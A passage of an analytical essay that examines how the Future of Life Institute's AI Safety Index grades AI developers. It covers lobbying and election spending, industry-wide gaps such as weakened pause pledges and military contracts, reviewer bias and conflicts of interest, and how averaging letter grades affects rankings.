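The entries also cover lobbying in Europe. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI lobbied officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses.

The institute's grading scale covers the direction of a company's efforts but mentions no amount of money. To earn an A in Information Sharing, the domain that contains this indicator, a company should advocate stronger safety standards. A D is for a company whose messaging "discourages stronger oversight". The reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety rules. They also complained that the way Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, speaks about risk does not match Google's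 political conduct.

The reviewers' verdicts do not always match the evidence. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, although the institute's entry lists no public stance on it. They may have been referring to a letter, described in the same entry, in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global rules instead of adding his own requirements. In the institute's account, OpenAI did not explicitly take a side on the bill in the letter, but the letter is hard to read as support.

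Two of the nine entries mention election money. Anthropic's entry covers only its first gift to Public First Action, because the second came after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's entry covers Leading the Future, including Brockman's role and Lehane's denial that OpenAI funds it directly. No entry gives a company's total spending on federal lobbying.

The companies' entries are uneven. Meta's includes the trade association that opposed the Illinois bill but omits the tens of millions of dollars that Meta had pledged to its own election groups in 2025. xAI's includes Musk's support for SB 1047 but omits the $250 million that, according to Birhane and colleagues, he gave to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had many reasons to support Trump, so perhaps only a little of that money should count. Mistral's entry contains only its chief executive's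 opinion that the AI Act is "far from ideal" but workable, and omits Cédric O.

The Index therefore covers political conduct, which most of the CPI's sources do not. The gaps in its coverage mostly concern money and personal connections, and the clearest are in the entries for the companies that ranked fourth, seventh and last. If these gaps affected the grades at all, they probably helped Meta, xAI and Mistral more than Anthropic. Critics of the CPI, by contrast, say its omissions help the countries near the top.

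One reason may be that Anthropic announced its gift. Raters can record a donation that a company publicises, but they have to find the connection themselves when it works through an association or a separate committee. The announcement did not hurt Anthropic's rating, because the reviewers approved of the cause. Announcing an equally large gift to the other side might have lowered a company's rating.

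Chinese companies influence rules in ways that American lobbying reports do not capture. Alibaba helped to draft China's compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content, and DeepSeek helped with a voluntary standard on the security of generative AI. The institute treats such work as engagement with regulation. Birhane and colleagues list direct involvement in rulemaking as a possible mechanism of capture if a company has no legal mandate for it. Alibaba's entry does not describe what the company asked for during the drafting, so it does not show whether the contribution was public service or self-interest.

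### Do the best-rated companies lobby most?

If leaving out lobbying sums favoured the best-rated companies, those companies should be among the biggest spenders. A rough check is to compare how the five American developers rank by overall score in the Index and by lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026.

| | Index score | Rank by score | Rank by lobbying | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
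| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation for the five companies is 1 − 108 ÷ 120, or 0.1, which means the two orders are almost unrelated. If we leave out xAI, because X is a doubtful substitute for it, the correlation becomes 1 − 108 ÷ 60, or −0.8. Among the remaining four, the better-rated companies appear to lobby less. The companies come in the same order by second-quarter lobbying, so using those figures would change neither result.

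A single company can thus turn no relationship into a strong one, which is a good reason to distrust both numbers. Even a correlation of −0.8 is weak evidence with four companies. Of the 24 possible ways to order them, 8 give a correlation at least that far from zero, so chance alone would produce one a third of the time.

The table shows that Anthropic and OpenAI, which top the Index, spent less on lobbyists than Meta and Google. This weakens the suspicion that the companies with the best scores are the heaviest lobbyists. Lobbying totals also rise with the size of a company and the number of laws that affect it. Leaving out these totals seems to favour the largest and richest corporations, which in this group do not have the best safety scores.

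If a rater counted election money, Anthropic's $40 million would put it near the top of the spenders, alongside Meta. OpenAI would stay near the bottom if the rater counted only the company's own money, but not if the rater included Brockman's. The answer to the tilt test therefore depends on what the rater counts, and a rater could probably get either answer without saying anything false.

### Amount or direction

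Anthropic's record counts against it if a rating judges how much a developer spends, but in its favour, as it did with the institute's reviewers, if the rating judges which policies the developer supports. The choice of measure matters more for Anthropic than for any other developer in the Index, because Anthropic combines heavy spending with public support for safety laws.

One reason to count the amount a company gives is that a politician whom Public First Action helped to elect because she favours safety laws may also take Anthropic's calls about defence contracts or chip exports. This fits Ang's idea of access money well, since a payment that buys privileged access is useful to the company whatever its public purpose. Counting dollars also means the rater does not have to decide which laws are good. People who disagree about SB 53 can still agree that Anthropic gave $40 million, and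 both sides can object to companies having so much influence over the laws that govern them.

However, a simple count of dollars would treat a campaign for independent audits as no better than a campaign against them, although one could make AI safer and the other more dangerous. It would give X's $190,000 the best mark among the five American companies, even though xAI took no public position on most of the laws in the table. It would also give a company that wants safety rules a reason to stay out of politics while its opponents spend freely.

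Counting the direction of spending makes more sense for a safety rating. The definition of legal but harmful conduct also supports this, since spending counts as harmful only if it raises risk or weakens oversight. But a rater then has to know which rules reduce risk. Some people will doubt that the Future of Life Institute is the right judge, because it campaigns on AI policy itself.

Critics charge that leading companies support regulation because it hurts their rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle. Some members of Congress suspect AI companies of this. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that some large companies use exaggerated fears about AI to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller ones. If these critics are right, the reviewers have rewarded Anthropic for something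 close to access money, a market privilege it obtained through politics.

The economics behind the charge are sound. If a law required every developer to pay for a $2 million audit, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent of it on the audit, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 4 percent. A law can also favour a company that already does what the law requires. Anthropic had published a safety framework before California made large developers do so, so it had less to change than a competitor without one.

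The laws Anthropic has actually endorsed fit the charge less well. SB 53's framework requirement applies to large developers, so it largely spares the start-ups that Anthropic supposedly wants to burden. The Illinois audits would be a new cost for Anthropic too, since it has "no independent audit", according to one of the institute's reviewers. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, because it might reasonably expect to bear the cost more easily than others or to win customers who value safety.

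But the opponents of regulation also have commercial motives. Leading the Future campaigns against liability rules and mandatory safety testing before release, both of which would cost AI developers and their investors money. If raters gave no credit for self-interested political efforts, these companies would earn almost none for what they do in politics. Raters learn more from what a proposed rule would do than from why a company supports or opposes it, because a rule can raise a rival's costs and still prevent an accident.

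The evidence of a company's position can also be mixed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill while its co-founder Greg Brockman was financing a group that opposes some kinds of safety regulation. OpenAI would rate higher if judged by its endorsement than if judged by Brockman's money. Anthropic opposed federal preemption in 2025, but when it endorsed SB 53 later that year, it said that advanced AI was better regulated by the federal government than by the states. Federal regulation could mean strong national rules or weak ones that replace stronger state laws, so a rater would need to see the federal bill to judge that position.

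AI companies fund both sides of the debate over regulation, which some critics of the industry overlook. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic had by then given $40 million to the other side, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser could more easily defend the claim that the public cannot see where all the money comes from.

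If the reviewers graded political spending as a seventh domain, weighted equally with the existing six, Anthropic would probably keep first place whether they judged the spending by its direction or its amount. If they judged by direction, Anthropic would do better than OpenAI and its lead would most likely grow. If they judged by amount, OpenAI would have to beat Anthropic by about 2.3 points in the new domain to overtake it, for example with a C+ against an F. That might happen if the reviewers counted only the companies' own money, but it is unlikely if they held OpenAI responsible for Brockman's contributions to Leading the Future.

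## Harmful practices that the whole industry has adopted

AI companies differ widely in their lobbying, but some harmful practices are common to nearly all of them. A rating can miss these even when the evidence is public and the right indicators exist.

### Rankings and fixed standards

Suppose that Alder averages 6 out of 10 on three safety indicators and Birch averages 4. The rating agency then adds a fourth indicator, on which both companies score zero:

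New score = (3 × old score + 0) ÷ 4

Alder drops to 4.5 and Birch to 3. Each loses a quarter of its score, so Alder is still first. A shared zero can narrow the gap between two companies but never reverse their order, so someone who sees only the order will not know that the scores have changed.

A fixed standard avoids this problem. If nine learner drivers all run a red light during their tests, the examiner fails all nine, including the best of them. The Future of Life Institute grades companies this way, so any number of them can fail. The nine companies' overall scores average 1.27, roughly a D+. If they were only ranked, their average rank would be fifth however careless they all were.

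Fixed grades can also show many companies getting worse at once, whereas in a ranking of the same companies, one can fall only if another rises. Of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, four got a lower overall grade in the summer and only Meta got a higher one. The two new indicators may explain some of the decline.

The CPI is less effective at measuring faults that all countries share. Its formula gives a score of 45 to any country at a source's baseline average, so a practice that was equally common everywhere in the baseline year would not have lowered any country's score.

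The institute's standard also depends partly on the industry. To get an A for Risk Assessment, a company needs "state-of-the-art evaluations", and what companies do helps determine the state of the art. If they all give up an expensive test, reviewers may gradually stop expecting it. But an A also requires independent review, which reviewers can demand even if no company has it.

Readers can also turn the grades back into a ranking. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, calls the Index a "safety ranking" that Anthropic led, although it immediately adds that the industry is failing to combat "existential" threats. Readers who remember only who came first miss this industry-wide failure, which is the more important result.

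### Tests that companies do not run

None of the nine developers ran a human uplift trial for its flagship model, though three had links to such trials of earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. One examined whether AI could do the work of a creative expert biologist. In the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on expert probing, long practical tasks and tests of knowledge.

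OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since it published the system card for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models in a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet. The institute found no mention of any trial by the other six companies.

A company could reasonably argue that it doesn't need to repeat a slow trial for every release. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be less capable than its Claude Mythos Preview model and similar to Opus 4.6 in several respects, so the earlier results may still be informative. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and it doesn't apply to a company that has never run a trial.

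Independent review of safety tests is just as rare. In such a review, outsiders check whether the company ran its own tests properly and drew the right conclusions, rather than testing the model themselves. The institute's entry on these reviews is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

The fixed standard does seem to catch this gap. The institute's scale for Risk Assessment associates a B with "limited external review" and a C with "little external input". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, and the lack of independent review is probably one reason none scored higher. That lack could not affect their order, because all three shared it.

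### Promises to pause

A pause pledge is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises.

Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Sabina Nong of the institute told Krishan that, under its newest policy, Anthropic will only consider a pause if its competitors pause too. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider how the model's risks compare with those of competitors' models. If this comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve the decision.

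OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. Nong said that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". The institute's own report is milder about Meta, saying that it has backslid.

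A serious argument for making a pause conditional is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and criticises the companies harshly, accepts that the people inside them "feel really trapped in this race".

But if Alder and Birch each promise to stop only if the other does, both can carry on without breaking their promises, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time.

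A joint pause would solve this problem. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they supported having that option. But according to the institute, their proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

The grades barely reflect the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change of policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic got a B- for its framework, the best grade of the nine. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next. This ranking makes some sense, because four of the other five companies have no framework of their own, and a weakened framework can still be better than none. But no indicator compares a company's current promises with its earlier ones.

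Such an indicator would be hard to design fairly. If reviewers deducted points for withdrawing a pledge, the four companies that had made one would drop relative to companies that had never promised anything. If reviewers gave points for having an unconditional pledge today, hardly any company would earn them and the ranking would barely change.

### Military work and the Minab strike

Military work has also become normal among Western developers. The institute says that four companies reversed earlier bans:

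| | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses | January 2024 |
| Meta | Allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use its Llama models | November 2024 |
| Anthropic | Began supplying Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir | November 2024 |
| Google | Deleted its promise not to pursue AI for weapons | February 2025 |

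In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Mistral earns between 10 and 15 percent of its revenue from defence. American officials accuse the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai of helping China's military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny this, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions.

People can disagree about whether this work is harmful. For example, OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril aims to defend soldiers against drones, and someone who thinks democracies need better weapons than their rivals may think refusing to help is more dangerous. The work still meets the definition of legal but harmful conduct, because it is easy to explain how an unreliable model could contribute to a wrongful death in war.

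The strike on the Minab school is the hardest case. The Washington Post suggested that the American military may have used Claude, through a system called Maven, to help choose the school as a target. The institute's evidence puts the death toll at 175 to 180, mostly girls aged seven to twelve, while its introduction refers to around 120 children. Amodei maintains that even if the military did use Claude there, that use "doesn't even violate our red lines".

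His answer follows from Anthropic's general position on war. The company argues that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves against autocratic adversaries, and that the government, not a private supplier, should make military decisions. It makes two exceptions. It rejects mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and says the law has not yet caught up with what AI makes possible. It also rejects fully autonomous weapons, because today's models "are simply not reliable enough". If an officer used Claude to help select a target and then made the decision himself, neither exception would apply.

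Anthropic's critics sometimes give this position too little credit. A company that approved or vetoed individual strikes would have a power over war that no voter gave it, and it would probably lack the secret information needed to use that power well. Anthropic also lost its Pentagon contract over its two exceptions. On 26 February, two days before the strike, Amodei had publicly refused to give them up.

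The rule is weak because it covers who makes the decision but not how well they make it. An officer who approves a long list of targets after a few seconds on each still complies, because a human made the final decision. Nong objects that Anthropic restricts uses rather than outcomes, which suggests a possible remedy. A supplier could require its military customers to report civilian deaths in operations that involved its model, and suspend the service if they refused. The Pentagon might well reject those terms, but a company could ask for them without choosing any targets itself.

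Most other developers' rules would probably have permitted the same use. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, with added limits on surveillance of Americans. Google says that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Mistral leaves decisions about use to its customers. Meta tells governments to follow international law, so its rules would have permitted the use only if the strike was lawful. The reviewers' criticism of Anthropic therefore also applies to how most of the industry supplies armies.

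### The peer ceiling

SaferAI has found a way to separate a single company's failures from those of the entire industry. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each of their 65 criteria. They call this score the peer ceiling, and it is 54 percent, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median company |
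|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 75% | 20% |
| How the company reduces risks | 54% | 21% |
| How it identifies risks | 47% | 16% |
| How it measures risks and sets limits | 39% | 17% |

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, which is all a ranking would show. It could reach the ceiling of 54 percent by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made. The remaining 46 points represent commitments that no company has made in full. Some of these are commitments to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet, on which most companies scored near zero.

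A company can also hardly use the common excuse that a commitment is impractical if a competitor has already made it. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for decision-making, where AI developers can copy older industries, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. For measuring risks, even the ceiling is only 39 percent, and the methods may not exist yet.

The figure has two limits. Each company may have accepted only the commitments that were easy for it, so adopting all of them could be much harder. The ceiling can also fall if the leading company weakens its practices. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, and no other company scored above 25 percent. If Anthropic abolished the post, the ceiling for that criterion would drop to 25 percent and the other companies would look much closer to the best available practice. Comparing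 companies with a perfect score would still show the loss, so raters need a fixed standard as well as a comparison with peers.

### How new laws move the line

Some of these shared practices are becoming illegal. Three American states and the European Union have laws that apply to developers of the most capable models:

| Law | Status | Main requirements | Lawful omission that becomes a violation |
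|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report risk assessments with each new model | Having no framework; releasing a model without reporting the assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Going without an audit |
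| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of general-purpose models | Leaving those risks unexamined |

The Illinois law goes furthest on independent review. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that legislators modelled it on the Californian and New York laws. It differs from them in requiring an audit. According to the institute's summary, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

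But the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Illinois law. Those obligations centre on the company's own framework, so the law encourages vague promises, much as SB 53 does. It is unknown whether this incentive helped weaken the pause pledges, and OpenAI's change in April 2025 came before SB 53 became law.

The three state laws require a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, does require signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

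Existing rules largely do not address the other practices. The EU code mentions human uplift studies only as one example of a suitable test. The state laws require companies to describe their danger thresholds and safeguards, but the provisions the institute cites do not require an unconditional promise to pause. The institute lists no law for its indicator on military use.

Federal law could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but this rests on voluntary commitments, so a company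 that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

A fixed standard can keep ratings consistent while the law is changing. A company that goes without an audit in both 2027 and 2028 will have broken Illinois law only in 2028, but its conduct will be equally risky in both years. A rating based on violations would drop suddenly in 2028, whereas the institute's reviewers can give the same grade in both years.

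### Who gains from shared gaps

The AI Safety Index covers some of the harmful practices that the whole industry has adopted. It records missing trials and reviews, and its low grades reflect at least some of these gaps. It is weaker on withdrawn promises, for which it has no indicator, and on military work, which its reviewers weighed unevenly.

These gaps do little to favour one company over another. Stricter marking of a fault that all nine companies share would not change their order, and penalising the abandoned pledges more heavily would mostly lower the scores of the top four. A hospital using the Index to choose between Anthropic and Mistral would probably make the same choice under stricter marking.

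A ranking can mislead a legislator who wants to know whether AI companies can regulate themselves. If she hears only that Anthropic came first, she may assume that at least one company has the problem under control. That mistake benefits the whole industry, including the companies that came last.

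## Who grades, and how many findings become one grade

Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index depends on the judgement of seven outside reviewers. Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose the indicators and gathered the evidence, the reviewers graded the companies in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. Bias could enter at any step, and averaging can also hide serious faults that the reviewers noticed.

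### The seven reviewers

| Reviewer | Position |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer science professor at Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor at the University of Montreal, works on existential risk |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor at HEC Montréal, works on responsible AI development |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor at Wisconsin-Madison, works on reliable AI |
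| Yi Zeng | Professor at Renmin University, founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety |
| Robert Trager | Director of an AI governance programme at Oxford |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation |

Business executives supply part of the CPI's data, and they may be lenient about influence that benefits companies like their own. The Index's reviewers probably lean toward strictness. Their biographies list no current jobs at AI developers, and some have publicly condemned the industry. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell demanding proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is as low as one in a hundred million, a standard he takes from nuclear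 reactors.

Reviewers with such views could still be right, since people who study AI's dangers for a living may be alarmed because of what they know. But the institute picked the panel, and equally qualified optimists would probably have given higher grades.

Equally harsh marking, like a fault that all nine companies share, leaves their order unchanged, except near the bottom, where a company that already has an F cannot be graded lower. It would matter more if the panel favored companies that share its worries. One indicator in the Information Sharing domain covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. Mistral's Arthur Mensch has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". If Mensch honestly believes this, the indicator counts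 an opinion against his company. The institute could reply that his opinion is relevant evidence because a company is unlikely to prepare for a danger its chief executive dismisses.

The published grades allow a rough check on how much this matters. The institute converts letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Views about catastrophe and regulation should have the most influence in two domains, Existential Safety and Information Sharing. If we drop both and average the other four, Anthropic gets 2.7, OpenAI 2.2, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.3 and Mistral 0. Only Z.ai and Alibaba change places. Mistral's last place therefore does not depend on its chief executive's views about catastrophe, though the panel's outlook could still have affected the remaining grades.

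The institute's staff have as much influence as the reviewers, because they decide what goes into the evidence sheets. Sabina Nong, who led that work, told Krishan that "corporate self-governance is just in itself inadequate". A researcher with that view might look harder for failures than for successes. But some of the clearest gaps in the sheets, such as the omission of the money Meta pledged to its election groups, help the companies. These gaps look more like the result of limited time than of hostility.

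As precautions, the staff applied the same search methods to every company, preferred companies' own documents to second-hand reports, and explained Chinese regulation to reviewers who might not know it. The institute publishes the sheets and invites corrections, so a company can dispute specific sentences in its entry.

### The raters' own interests

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules, which its home page lists beside the Index. The institute therefore grades companies on their attitude to regulation while it spends money to bring regulation about. Low grades also help its campaign, because the case for new laws would be weaker if the companies were earning As.

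However, the institute also needs the companies to take the Index seriously. More than half of them now answer its survey, though Tegmark told Axios that they had little or no interest in taking part at first. They would have less reason to answer if they thought the result was fixed in advance.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed the statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed too, but none of those companies' leaders did.

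The survey indicator is easy to defend because the answers fill gaps in the public evidence. The statement is a more doubtful measure of safety. A careful company might support strict testing but oppose a ban on superintelligence, and it would get no credit here because it disagrees with the institute about the remedy.

SaferAI's conflict of interest is more direct. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 also credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. SaferAI then gave G42's framework 24 percent, placing it third of 12, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

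Most of G42's advantage comes from risk governance, one of the four parts of the rating. G42 scored 38 percent there, while the median was 20. In the other three parts it was within three points of the median. With a median score for governance, G42 would have had about 20 percent overall, roughly level with Google DeepMind.

SaferAI may have marked its own work generously, but G42's third place could also be fair by SaferAI's standard. The rating's criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI's researchers helped develop, and a company they advise will naturally write the kind of document they think is good. G42's rank is therefore weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta, even if nobody at SaferAI did anything wrong.

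In SaferAI's study, two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. The main safeguard is openness. The study includes a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, along with the weight of every criterion, so readers can look up why G42 got 38 percent. The Future of Life Institute's safeguard is to use outside graders, but it keeps their individual grades confidential.

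In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored companies on 42 safety policies. It published the spreadsheet, so readers can enter different scores and see how the totals change.

### From 37 indicators to one score

The Index's reviewers do not grade individual indicators. They read the evidence for a domain and give each company a single letter. Not every reviewer grades every domain. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C and a C for governance, for example, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.0 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.33. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If the indicators within a domain also counted equally, an indicator in a small domain would have much more influence than one in a large domain:

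| Domain | Indicators | Share of total for each | Most that one could change the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance | 4 each | 1/24 | 0.18 |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 | 0.12 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 | 0.08 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes that a company goes from an F to an A+ on one indicator, a change of 4.3 points. Engagement with AI regulation could change a company's overall score by at most 0.07, the same as answering the survey, and military use could change it by at most 0.08. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so neither indicator could have put OpenAI first under equal weights.

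The table also helps to assess Mistral's complaint that the Index penalises open models. The indicator most obviously biased against them measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. If Mistral got no marks on this indicator but deserved full marks, correcting that would raise its overall score from 0.33 to 0.41, still below the 0.47 of DeepSeek, which also releases its models openly.

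Equal weights are only an assumption, however, because the institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters and does not publish their choices. One reviewer could give military work half the weight in Current Harms while another ignores it. The written grading scale offers little guidance on this, because it describes safety failures, resistance to attack and control of serious harm but does not mention military use.

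As with its military work, Anthropic would have to lose about 2.3 points in a single domain before OpenAI drew level. For a fall from an A+ to an F in political engagement to cause that loss, the indicator would need about 53 percent of the weight in Information Sharing. We find it hard to believe that reviewers gave one indicator out of ten that much weight.

There is a good case for letting experts decide how much each finding counts. Fixed weights could give a missing watermark the same importance as the mass production of sexual images of children, and companies could raise their scores by working on whatever was easiest. A reviewer with discretion can fail xAI in Current Harms because of what people did with Grok. But outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer applied the same priorities to every company. The institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

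### How much a small gap means

Z.ai's overall score was 0.01 higher than Alibaba's, even though the two companies have the same letter grade in five domains and Alibaba has the better grade in the sixth, governance (a D- against an F). Z.ai's lead must come from decimal differences that don't show up in the published letters.

Z.ai also qualified for credit on both indicators connected with the institute's own projects, while Alibaba qualified for neither. Under equal weights, these two indicators could be worth up to 0.14 points, far more than the gap between the companies. Both companies got a D for Information Sharing, so the reviewers may have given the indicators little weight. But nobody outside the institute can rule out that signing its statement moved Z.ai from sixth place to fifth.

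The previous edition, from winter 2025, had a similar cluster. The Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth with 1.17, Z.ai fifth with 1.12 and Meta sixth with 1.10. One indicator out of ten could have accounted for the whole difference between sixth place and fourth. xAI's later fall to 0.65 was much too large for one indicator to explain.

The CPI comes with a margin of error, but the Index's scorecard has none. To illustrate how large one might be with invented numbers, suppose five reviewers graded each of the six domains, and each grade was typically off by two-thirds of a letter. If their errors were independent, the typical error in a company's overall score would be 0.67 ÷ √30, or about 0.12, and the typical error in the gap between two companies would be about 0.17. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more than twice that, so it would probably be real, while Z.ai's lead over Alibaba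 would be noise. The true margins could be larger if reviewers influence one another or share blind spots.

Letter grades also exaggerate some changes. The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter, with a C+ starting at 2.3. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, though one passage in the institute's report still gives it a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Anthropic, at 2.66, missed a B- by 0.04.

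### How averaging can hide a failure

Suppose Alder gets a B in five domains and an F in Current Harms because its models keep injuring people. Birch gets a C+ in all six.

Alder's average = (5 × 3.0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.5

Birch's average = 2.3

Alder ranks higher, although its products are dangerous and Birch's are only mediocre. In a plain average, good paperwork offsets bad conduct point for point, so a company that improves its published documents from a D to a B gains as much as it would lose if its record on harm fell from a B to a D.

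A geometric mean makes this harder. The rater multiplies the six grades and takes the sixth root. Low grades then reduce the overall grade more than they would in an ordinary average, and a single zero makes it zero, so Alder would score 0 and Birch would still score 2.3. The United Nations adopted a geometric mean in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

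The rater could also cap each company's total, for example at one full letter above its grade in its worst domain. Alder's F would then limit it to 1.0, a D, while Birch would keep its C+.

The grades published for Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate how these methods would work in practice. Anthropic's letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, and OpenAI's to 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7.

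| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| Plain average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of the letters | 2.45 | 2.05 | 0.40 |
| Cap of one letter above the worst domain | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| Worst domain only | 1.30 | 1.30 | None |

The plain averages are lower than the published scores because rounding each domain score down to a letter grade discards part of it. Anthropic stays ahead under a geometric mean, and the cap cuts its lead by more than half. If only the worst domain counted, the two companies would tie, because both got a D+ for Existential Safety.

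These methods work badly for the other companies. Six of the nine have an F in Existential Safety, so a geometric mean of the letters would give all six a zero. Meta would tie with Mistral, although Meta had better grades in the other five domains. A rater could avoid this by counting an F as a small positive number, but the result would then depend heavily on the number chosen. Meta's geometric mean is 0.80 if an F counts as 0.1 and 1.05 if it counts as 0.5. Both values are possible, since an F seems to cover any domain score below 0.7.

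Changing the formula would also do little to make the grade reflect legal but harmful conduct, because most of the offsetting happens inside the domains, before the overall score is calculated. For Current Harms, a reviewer combines Anthropic's military work with its test results, its privacy policy and its other marks. The resulting B- is too high to trigger a cap and hardly lowers a geometric mean. The cap in the table lowers Anthropic's grade because of its weak plans for controlling future AI, not because of anything it did with the Pentagon.

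Lobbying is even harder to see in the grade. It shares a domain with nine other indicators, and on several of them a company can earn credit by publishing documents or signing pledges. A company with excellent disclosure could fight every safety law and still get a respectable grade for Information Sharing, unless its reviewers gave lobbying extra weight.

Anthropic has the best or equal best letter grade in every domain, so any formula that rewards higher domain grades will put it first or in a tie for first. Its lead therefore does not come from averaging, and reviewers would have to change the domain grades to produce a different winner.

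### How far raters disagree

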